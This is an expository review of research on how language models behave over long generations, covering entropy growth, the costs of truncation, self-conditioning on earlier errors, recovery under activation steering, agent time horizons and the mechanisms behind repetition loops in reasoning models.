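They then imagine a very simple model that trains by counting m tokens drawn independently from such a distribution. It generates by picking tokens at random from its training data until it emits one that it saw only once in training. From then on, the rollout is derailed, and its entropy per step is higher by a constant C.

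If the training data were "the cat saw the dog and the dog saw rain", three of the ten tokens ("cat", "and" and "rain") would occur only once. The chance q of derailing at each step would be 3/10. In realistic data q is much smaller, and as long as qt is small, about a share qt of rollouts have derailed by step t. The average entropy at that step is therefore

starting entropy + q · t · C,

which rises in a straight line. Added up over L steps, the excess is about qCL²/2. This is the same quadratic growth as in imitation learning, and it has the same cause, since a derailed rollout never recovers.

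More training data lowers q, because some tokens that had occurred once now occur twice. But a larger sample also contains new rare tokens. For an unlimited vocabulary and large m, the two effects combine to make q proportional to

m^(1/α − 1).

With α = 1.1 the exponent is −0.09, so ten times as much data multiplies q by 0.81. With α = 1.5 the exponent is −0.33, and the same increase multiplies q by 0.46. If q is 0.0002 and C is 5 nats, the excess at step 500 is 0.5 nats. Ten times the data would reduce it to 0.41 nats with α = 1.1 and to 0.23 nats with α = 1.5. Reducing it to 0.05 nats would take 100 billion times the data with α = 1.1 and 1,000 times with α = 1.5.

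The formula predicts exponents of −0.10 for the stories and −0.33 for the code, which are reasonably close to the measured values. For the Wikipedia articles it gives +0.09, which would mean more data makes things worse. However, the derivation holds only if α is above 1, because otherwise the frequencies in an unlimited vocabulary cannot add up to 1.

The agreement is suggestive, but it rests on three datasets, and Cao and colleagues say more are needed. The formula is also in terms of the amount of data, while the experiments vary the number of parameters. The comparison assumes that the two grow together, but the Pythia models, for example, were all trained on the same data. Also, a real network does not break down at every unusual word. The proposed explanation is that ideas and phenomena are as heavy-tailed as words, and that a model memorises some of them from a single example and later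 generates them without having learned how to continue from them. This requires entropy in a single rollout to jump after something rare, but the published curves average over thousands of rollouts and so do not show whether it does.

### The cost of truncation

The usual remedy is to lower the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, or to apply a cut such as top-p, which removes them. In the four-word example, suppose people write the words at exactly the rates the model gives. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 1.21 to 0.93 nats but raises the log loss from 1.21 to 1.32. A top-p cut of 0.9 gives "that" a probability of zero, so the log loss becomes infinite as soon as anyone writes it. Log loss can therefore measure diversity: it is low only if the model gives a fair probability to everything people write.

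The drawback arises because truncation applies to every prediction. The base model's predictions were about right after human text and became too uncertain only after its own text. A lower temperature sharpens all of them, including those that were already about right.

Cao and colleagues compared temperatures from 1 down to 0.8 and found this trade-off throughout. The temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar for small and large models. They suggest this is one reason people still use about as much truncation with large models as with small ones.

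Instruction tuning, which trains a base model further to follow requests, similarly lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text in most of the models. In Qwen2.5 the effect grew with model size, and in the largest models the error reversed, with entropy falling below log loss. These models' predictions during generation are more confident than their log loss on human text justifies. In Llama 3, tuning seemed to increase excess entropy instead, but the team suspects a fault in how their software split text into tokens for those models.

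This helps explain how assistants can write long, coherent answers even though the base models they are built on drift. The loss of diversity matters most when someone needs many different outputs, for example to generate training data or to sample several attempts at a hard problem.

### Calibration without the cost

In theory the trade-off is avoidable. Braverman and colleagues proved that a different kind of temperature can calibrate a model without raising its log loss. This temperature raises the probability of each *complete text* to a power and then rescales, whereas ordinary temperature does this one token at a time.

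Suppose a text can begin with X or Y, each with probability 0.5. X has only one possible ending, while Y has 100 equally likely ones. Ordinary temperature leaves X and Y at 50% each because it rescales the first token's probabilities without accounting for the endings. With a power of 2, the whole-text version gives the single X text a weight of 0.5², or 0.25. Each Y text gets a weight of 0.005², and all 100 together get 0.0025, so X now has a probability of 99%. Whole-text rescaling steers away from tokens that lead to high uncertainty later, but it cannot be computed for real models because it requires a sum over every possible text.

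Cao and colleagues replace that sum with an estimate of the *future entropy* F, the total entropy of the rest of the text if the model picks a given token. The token's new probability is proportional to

p^(1 + λ) · e^(−λF),

where p is its old probability and λ sets the strength. In the example, F is 0 for X and ln 100 for Y. With λ = 1 the weights are again 0.25 and 0.0025.

Their theorem assumes that a learning algorithm can predict F with an average error of at most δ. The adjusted model's calibration error is then at most about 2δ per step, plus a small term for imperfect tuning of λ, and its log loss is no higher than before. The procedure works backwards from the last token, because the future entropy at each step depends only on later steps. Neural networks can plausibly predict F, since they can learn many similar quantities, but nobody has tested how accurately. The procedure is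 also impractical as stated, because it needs a separate predictor for each position and candidate token, or about 51 million predictors for 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000.

Looking only a few tokens ahead is feasible. Braverman and colleagues corrected an LSTM with a one-step lookahead, which lowered the perplexity of its long rollouts by almost 20 points. In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, Ahmed and Singh (2026) look at most four tokens ahead and save computation by checking only the candidates that could still be chosen in the random draw. The entropy of their method's output stayed close to the target, while top-p and similar truncation methods missed it even after tuning.

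Their method, EPIC, also produced better text. A language model judge preferred its stories to a tuned rival method's 58% of the time, compared with 51% for top-p, and the stories were more varied. On school mathematics problems, EPIC scored 85.4%, against 79.3% for greedy decoding and 74.4% for top-p. The mathematics result is weak evidence, however, because all the reported percentages fit a test of just 82 problems, which would make the lead over greedy decoding five problems.

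### Why other studies find falling entropy

Several newer studies seem to contradict the rise. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) tracked the *branching factor* (e raised to the average entropy per token) along the outputs of Llama and other models. It usually fell as the text went on, in both base and tuned models. The tuned models also started much lower, in some cases at 1.2 effective choices per token, compared with 12 for the base model.

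The main difference is probably the sampling. Yang and colleagues used top-p with p = 0.9, while the studies that found a rise sampled from the full distribution. A top-p cut removes most of the unlikely tokens that could derail a rollout. Yang and colleagues also computed entropy over only the remaining tokens, which excludes the removed ones from the measurement. Their result does not show that truncated text is calibrated, because they did not compare its entropy with log loss on human text. Falling entropy can also be a fault, as in a repetition loop, where it falls almost to zero.

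Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, sampled many answers to the same prompt and checked whether the longer ones had more or less entropy per token. In base models, longer answers tended to have less, which suggests redundancy. Fine-tuning mostly shifted the relationship toward longer answers having more. Since the study compares answers of different lengths, it does not show how entropy changes within a single answer.

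*Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares generated text with a corpus of American English and estimates an entropy per word of about 0.57 to 0.62 for the models, 0.72 for human writing and 1.26 for speech. These estimates are consistent with the finding that models can be too predictable, but the paper does not establish the cause.

Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again in most models as they wrote more. At least with top-p sampling, the random context did not usually leave a model permanently uncertain. Models may recover less easily when sampling from the full distribution, because the sampler keeps adding unlikely tokens before the model's uncertainty can fall.

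## How a model responds to its own earlier mistakes

After making a mistake, a model may return to normal output or make mistakes more often than before, and researchers have observed both. *Self-recovery* is a return to roughly the quality the output would have had without the earlier errors. *Self-conditioning* is a rise in a model's error rate when its context contains its own earlier errors. The evidence for self-recovery comes mainly from ordinary prose, and the evidence for self-conditioning from tasks in which each step has one right answer.

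### Recovery in ordinary prose

In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019, originally titled *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*), He, Zhang and colleagues trained a small transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue four kinds of opening: real text, its own text, real text with the words shuffled, and words picked at random from the vocabulary. If errors accumulate, the model should write noticeably worse text after a long opening of its own than after a real one. With 100-token openings, they saw no clear difference. The model wrote fairly good text even after shuffled words, and its output after random words still had some basic sentence structure.

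One study tested for exposure bias by dividing the quality of text that followed a real opening by the quality of text that followed one the model had written. Exposure bias should push this ratio above 1, and accumulating errors should make it grow with the length of the opening. The study used several automatic scores, including BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in a text also occur in reference texts. For openings of 20 to 60 tokens, the BLEU ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. Only the ratio for a diversity score rose, reaching 1.008. Human raters gave continuations of 60-token openings an average of 3.61 out of 5 when the opening was real and 3.59 when the model had written it. They judged continuations about 3% less consistent with the model's own openings, but this gap did not grow with the length of the opening.

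Artificial damage had a larger effect. Replacing 30% of the opening with random tokens lowered quality by about 10%. Shuffling the opening also clearly lowered quality, but the effect faded when the model wrote some text of its own before the scored passage. He et al. suggest that a model's own text stays within its "comfort zone", and that self-recovery offsets much of the remaining damage.

These results are compatible with the rise in entropy over long rollouts, because the openings were short. If a rollout derails with a probability of 0.0002 per token and never recovers, only about 1% of rollouts have derailed by token 60, but 18% have by token 1,000. Derailment would therefore have little effect on an average over short texts. The ratio is also a poor measure of general quality. As He and colleagues point out, a model that ignored its context completely would pass the test, since no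 opening could affect it.

### More errors after errors

Sinha and colleagues built a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the user names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. The prompts provide both the plan and the knowledge, so any failure lies in carrying out the steps.

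One experiment tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, using 100 rollouts for each. The models had to answer without writing out any working. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its rollouts within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the rollouts to contain a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no more knowledge at turn 50 than at turn 1.

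The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when they did only one of these tasks. When the user supplied the numbers and the models only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when the models also had to look up the numbers.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, and the decline came from new mistakes rather than from earlier errors carried forward. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the *change* from the previous answer was right. If the true total is 50, the model has answered 53, and the next number is 20, then an answer of 73 counts as a correct update even though the true total is now 70.

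A model could make more mistakes in later turns because the context is longer or because it contains earlier errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, in the same format and with a chosen share of errors. When the history was entirely correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 came from the length of the context. They then measured accuracy at turn 100 while raising the share of errors in the history. The context stayed about the same length, so any further drop had to come from the errors.

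When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, but larger models did better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. Even these models became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose. Sinha and colleagues relate this to *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A model that is good at continuing patterns may also continue a pattern of wrong answers.

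The experiment establishes the effect under controlled conditions, but using a lookup table is far from most real work. Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic settings by examining labelled records of failed runs on three tests for agents, which are models that act in several steps through tools or a simulated environment. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are loose because the criteria included repeated unsuccessful actions and plans based on earlier misjudgements, and nobody tested whether replacing the earlier mistakes would prevent the later ones.

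### Thinking and checking

*Thinking models* are trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before each answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make each turn more independent. The reasoning that the models wrote did not refer to their earlier answers. The experiment does not show how much each reason contributes.

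Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when instructed to think step by step. In this test, the working from earlier turns had to stay in the context, because without it the models soon stopped writing out their steps. The researchers therefore had to generate flawed working as well as wrong answers for the history, which makes the comparison less controlled.

Instructing models to check the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up the available context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely benefited. They often failed at the check itself, sometimes because of arithmetic errors. Taking a majority vote over several answers at each turn gave only a small improvement.

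Thinking also increased how much a model could do within one turn. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how many words' values a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out any working, none of the models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, got beyond six words. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

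The counts measure a different ability from the multi-turn test, since the model sees the whole list at once. A network could in principle learn to add such a list without working through it in order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel. Without writing out intermediate steps, no model could reliably multiply even two matrices. As before, thinking helped substantially.

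### Carrying a wrong value forward

A single error can also persist without causing any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message, and scored three tasks separately. The model had to count the records so far, process the current record by copying its code in capitals and adding two numbers, and recognise any code that had appeared before. Thinking mode was off, and all the model's answers stayed in the context. Serval used 20 different ledgers and repeated the experiment on a second machine.

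On the first machine, the counter made no errors in 8,000 steps. Errors in processing the current record stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse, as its hazard rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Part of that rise came from the design of the task, since a code can recur after 150 or 300 steps only late in the ledger. The model missed 20 of 80 repeats at a distance of 150 steps. At distances of 5 and 40 steps, its miss rate was no higher in the second half than in the first. It also began to report new codes as duplicates, once in the first half and 39 times in the second. Serval then counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the context. The hazard still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. The counts are small, but self-conditioning cannot explain these errors, because the context contained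 no earlier ones.

To test the counter, Serval altered one of the model's answers around step 100 to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it, although its context still contained all the records it had received. Sinha and colleagues' method would score the later answers as correct updates. When each message began with a reminder of the last correct count, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

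Irrelevant text could also break the counter. Serval placed a block of it before each message and ran the model for 200 steps, with and without a reminder.

| Text added to the messages | Runs with a counter error | Answers with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and a neutral line as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
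| Irrelevant block and the correct count every time | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block, and the correct count once after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

After the single reminder, 8 of the 15 affected runs stayed correct for at least five steps, but 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. In another set of runs, text meant to help also caused errors: repeating the task rules before every record broke the counter in 6 of 8 runs, and a list of the codes seen so far broke it in all 20. None of the blocks had a comparable effect on how the model processed the current record.

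The successful reminders came from software that knew the right count, which an ordinary user may not know. The results also cover only one small model and a count that goes up by one each time. Serval notes that the running total in Sinha and colleagues' task went wrong while this counter stayed correct, probably because adding a looked-up number is harder than adding one.

### Recovery during a continuing disturbance

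McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, disturbed the network itself during generation, whereas in the experiments described so far the damage was in the text. Their method, *activation steering*, adds a fixed direction to the model's hidden states at every generated token. They took the directions from *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that break hidden states down into often interpretable features, such as cooking terms. They chose features unrelated to the question and set the strength so that a first attempt scored about 30 out of 100.

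In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about how to calculate probabilities while being steered towards the topic of body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. Another language model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The steering stayed on throughout, and the second attempt still contained a stray reference to optics.

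Llama-3.3-70B restarted explicitly in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The improvement rate was below 1% for Llama-3.1-8B and for Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these rates exclude responses that returned to the topic without comment. Five models from two families are too few to show whether size, architecture or training accounts for the difference.

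McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether the model had to detect the disturbance internally to restart. They copied the beginnings of off-topic responses into a fresh run of Llama-3.3-70B without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching test. The off-topic text alone is therefore enough to trigger a correction. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

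Recent on-topic text also helped the model stay on topic after a correction. Under steering, a response with no prepared opening scored 8.7 for relevance. When the researchers supplied an on-topic opening, the steered continuation scored 30.4. The text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text thus accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

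### How long current agents work reliably

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of the tasks in the test.

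Stronger models have appeared since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving at some abilities but were weaker on tasks that required judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

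The exact time horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate of growth changed by less than 10%. Everyday work may also be harder than the benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

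An agent with a horizon of several hours can make unrecoverable errors only rarely. If a run generates 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, and the chance of an unrecoverable error is the same at every token, that chance can be no higher than about 7 in a million. The horizon alone does not show whether the agent makes very few errors, repairs many of them, or makes many that do not matter.

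A constant error rate per minute of human work would also fix the ratio between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under four hours. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts that the philosopher Toby Ord first found that a constant rate fitted METR's data well, but changed his view after later fits suggested that the rate falls as a task goes on.

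Zhao shows that the curves cannot support this conclusion, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks have a 10% chance of failure in every hour and the other half have a 60% chance, 35% of runs fail in the first hour, but only about 25% of the remaining runs fail in the second. The overall failure rate falls, even though each task's rate is constant, because most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks. The same curve could even come from tasks whose failure rates rise over time. Difficulty also does not increase evenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes.

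If the hazard (the rate of failure at each moment, given no failure so far) stays constant during a task, four runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a four-hour task. The task length at which all four runs have a 50% chance of succeeding should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, which is the length at which a single run has a 50% chance. In an analysis that Zhao cites, it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this suggests that the hazard rises during a task.

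That reading assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by giving two open reasoning models the same problems at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to contribute most to the effect. So a longer task can be harder from the start, before the model has made any mistakes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a hazard that accelerates over a run, but METR's curves by themselves neither confirm nor rule out a constant rate.

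### What favours recovery

The chance of recovery can matter more than the chance of making a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. Suppose that at each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03 and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05. Without recovery, a run lasts about 53 steps on average. Halving the rate of new errors extends this to about 87 steps. If the error rate stays at 0.03 but contaminated runs recover with probability 0.5 per step, the average is about 387 steps.

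Models are more likely to recover from mistakes that are easy to notice. An answer about body positions clearly does not fit a question about probability, whereas a count of 110 looks as normal as a count of 100. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a set of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. Instructions can help. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of responses that restarted and improved rose from 3.8% to 14.8%.

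A model that notices a mistake may still fail to repair it. McKenzie and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction. It restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. To repair a mistake, the model also needs a reliable source for the right answer. In prose, the topic and the rules of grammar provide much of that guidance, and many continuations are acceptable, but a running total has only one correct value. The model can recalculate it from the start, which is long and error-prone, or rely on its last answer, which may be wrong. Serval's reminders worked because they put the correct value directly before the next step.

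External feedback can reveal an error, but the model may still be unable to fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for SWE-agent, an older coding agent that used GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Failed edits are more common in difficult code, where the next attempt is also more likely to fail, so this gap does not prove self-conditioning.

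Old mistakes can also be removed from the context. Sinha and colleagues used a sliding window that kept only the most recent turns, and the smaller the window was, the longer Gemma3-12B lasted. The window also shortened the context, which may explain part of the gain. Trimming suits a running total because the task requires only the last total and the next number. It does not correct a total that is already wrong, and it would make Serval's duplicate test impossible, since a code can recur 300 steps after its first appearance.

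## Why repetition loops start

A *repetition loop* is a stretch of output in which a model repeatedly generates the same or nearly the same text. Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with at least three repetitions of the same phrase. By this test, 74% of GPT-2 Large's passages were repetitive under greedy decoding, compared with 0.4% under top-p sampling with p = 0.95 and 0.3% of human-written passages. The researchers conjectured that human text keeps including unlikely words because people avoid stating the obvious, whereas greedy decoding always picks the most likely word. For this reason, they doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem.

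Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective. Log loss depends on the probability of the correct token, whereas greedy decoding simply picks the token that ranks first. Their *unlikelihood* objective adds a penalty of −ln(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is 2.3 for an unwanted repeat with a probability of 0.9, and 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.1. They first penalised tokens that had already appeared in the context, then penalised phrases that the model repeated in its own output. Under greedy decoding, the share of four-word sequences that were repeats fell from 44% to 6%, compared with 0.6% in human text.

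*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) instead attributes repetition to repetitive training data. Li, Lan and colleagues sorted the texts in each of five datasets by how repetitive they were, split each dataset into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. On this view, unlikelihood training works because it penalises the repetition that models learn from their training data, so its success does not prove that repetition has a different cause.

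Whether instruction tuning reduces repetition appears to depend on the data used. In text from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 48% of word pairs were repeats. After Li and colleagues tuned the model on Alpaca, an instruction dataset with little repetition, the share fell to 15%. When they instead used an instruction dataset built from Wikipedia, with almost twice as much repetition as Alpaca, the share rose to 54%. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the comparison shows that instruction tuning does not always reduce repetition.

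Loops became common again with reasoning models. Their training text contains a lot of restating, checking and starting over, which are good reasons to return to earlier material. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that loops of repeated statements are much more common in these models than in base or instruction-tuned ones. DeepSeek advises users of its R1 models to set the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition, and Qwen warns against greedy decoding in Qwen3's thinking mode. The problem persists in late 2026. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports an added training stage to counter loops in all six sizes, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters.

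### Looping on competition mathematics

The most detailed study of how these loops start is *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

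Several of the models were trained by *distillation*, in which a student model trains on text written by a teacher model. QwQ-32B is the teacher of the two OpenThinker3 models.

| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
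| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Every model looped less as the temperature rose, and looping had largely disappeared at the higher settings. Within each family, larger models looped less. These rates depend on the strict definition of a loop. A looser definition that counts any sequence of 10 tokens appearing 10 times raises QwQ-32B's rate from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the additional cases that the team inspected were harmless, such as a long algebraic expression that the solution needed repeatedly.

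Models usually looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared how often the model looped on the hardest and easiest thirds at temperature 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third and 13% to the easiest. The Phi-4 models were the exception because they often gave the answer and then endlessly repeated a remark about producing it in plain text, which happened more on problems they could solve.

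OpenThinker3-1.5B loops in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, loops in 4%. A perfect copy of the teacher would also loop in 4%, so most of the student's loops must come from differences between what the teacher's text contained and what the student learned. Pipis and colleagues call these differences *errors in learning* and propose two ways they cause loops.

### When the right step is hard to learn

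Suppose that at some point in the teacher's solutions, the next step of the argument follows with probability 0.7 and a step back, such as restating the problem, with probability 0.3. A student that learned these probabilities exactly would always take the next step under greedy decoding.

But the right step differs from problem to problem, and the student may be unable to predict which of five candidates the current problem needs. If each candidate is right equally often, each appears in 0.7/5, or 14%, of training cases, and the step back appears in 30%. The student minimizes log loss by matching these frequencies, which makes the step back the most likely single option, so greedy decoding picks it. If the step back returns the student to the same point, greedy decoding will probably pick it again.

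The general result covers n equally common kinds of context, each with its own right step. The training text takes the right step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, the same in every context, with probability p. If a learner cannot tell the contexts apart, its average log loss is

−p · ln(q₀) − ((1 − p)/n) · (ln(q₁) + … + ln(qₙ)),

where q₀ is the probability it gives the easy step and q₁ to qₙ are those it gives the others. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the loss is lowest when each equals its weight in the formula: p for the easy step and (1 − p)/n for each of the others. The easy step therefore wins under greedy decoding whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.3, three candidates are enough. Even if the training text steps back only 5% of the time, 20 candidates are enough.

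The easy step becomes the most likely single option, even though its probability is no higher than in the training text, because the other steps divide the remaining probability among themselves. In a language model, a "step" is a short run of tokens, such as one line of a proof. The same reasoning applies to these runs because log losses add up over tokens.

### A graph with one hard choice

To test this mechanism in isolation, Pipis and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on *star graphs*, adapting a task by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan. A star graph has a root with several arms, each a chain of nodes. The model reads a list of the connections, a start node one step before the root, and a goal node at the end of one arm. It must then write a walk from start to goal.

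Every node on an arm has only one way forward, which the model can look up in the list. At the root, the model has to choose an arm, and to find the right one it must trace the path back from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that transformers trained on next-token prediction can learn all the other steps and still choose at random at the root. In the training walks, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3.

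When there were five arms of four steps each, a transformer with 85 million parameters behaved much as the calculation predicts. Under greedy decoding, it often moved back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, whereas picking an arm at random and following it would succeed in 20%. With arms of two steps, the same network learned which arm to choose at the root, and the loops disappeared.

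Smaller networks looped even on a version with short arms. Under greedy decoding, the 12-layer network never returned from the root to the start, while a 2-layer network did so about 10 times per test and a 1-layer network about 53 times. This fits the higher looping rates of small reasoning models. Splitting among rivals does not fully explain the result, because the calculation predicts a probability of 0.3 for going back to the start, and the two small networks averaged 0.36 and 0.53 at the root. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks learn simple, common actions too strongly when they are small or have had little training.

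(The graph results here come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version had a fault in the training code, and the team retrained the affected models. The results for existing reasoning models did not change.)

### Making the same choice again

A loop can also start when no step is hard to learn. In a second experiment, the training walks took each of the five arms with equal probability, followed the arm to its end and returned to the start if the goal was not there. A perfect learner would give each arm a probability of 0.2. The trained transformer came close, with typical errors of about 0.05.

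The model made similar errors from one visit to the next. The same arm ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits to the root, compared with 20% if the ranking were random each time, so greedy decoding kept entering the same one or two arms. The most visited arm in each test received 11.8 visits on average. The model reached the goal in 44% of tests with greedy decoding, compared with about 99% at the positive temperatures tested.

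The model's copying of its earlier choices cannot be the full explanation, because the second-ranked arm also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding always enters the first-ranked arm.

These loops can also form without the small errors. If all five probabilities were exactly equal, greedy decoding with a fixed tie-breaking rule would enter the same arm every time. The training walks are no more likely to enter an untried arm than a visited one. When Pipis and colleagues lowered the probability of each visited arm by 0.1 in the training walks, the model never revisited an arm under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

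The two mechanisms can combine so that a failed attempt becomes the most likely next attempt. In a graph with ten arms, the training walks took the correct arm with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong arms with probability 0.125. Suppose a student cannot identify the correct arm but can recognise the wrong one it has just left. Its best prediction gives that arm a probability of 0.125 and divides the remaining 0.875 equally among the other nine, about 0.097 each. Greedy decoding then returns to the arm that has just failed. The trained model did loop under greedy decoding, with an average of 16.9 visits to the most visited arm, and it reached the goal in 15% of tests. At temperature 1, it reached the goal in 80%.

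### Signs of the same mechanisms in real models

Pipis and colleagues looked for both patterns in responses by OpenThinker3-1.5B. In one problem, the letters A to L are paired at random, and each pair is written as a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order. The model had to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. It correctly counted the possible pairings, but then kept repeating that each word is a sorted pair until it ran out of tokens.

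The team cut this response off just before the final loop and had the teacher, QwQ-32B, continue it under greedy decoding. The teacher made substantial progress without looping in all five runs, although not every run reached the right answer. The student looped in all five of its runs from the same point. The team also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, and GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's and 1 of the student's contained a key insight into the problem. The text before the cutoff therefore did not make a loop inevitable, and the student assigned much less probability to useful next steps than the teacher did.

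In the other response, the student had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It left the last digit out of a sum and reached the contradiction that this digit must be 0. It then restarted and made the same mistake several more times. Starting from the first contradiction, the teacher corrected the error in all five greedy runs. At temperature 0.7, the teacher escaped the loop in all 50 samples, while the student escaped in 19 of 50. This gap is far larger than the near-ties in the second graph experiment, so the case looks more like the combined mechanism.

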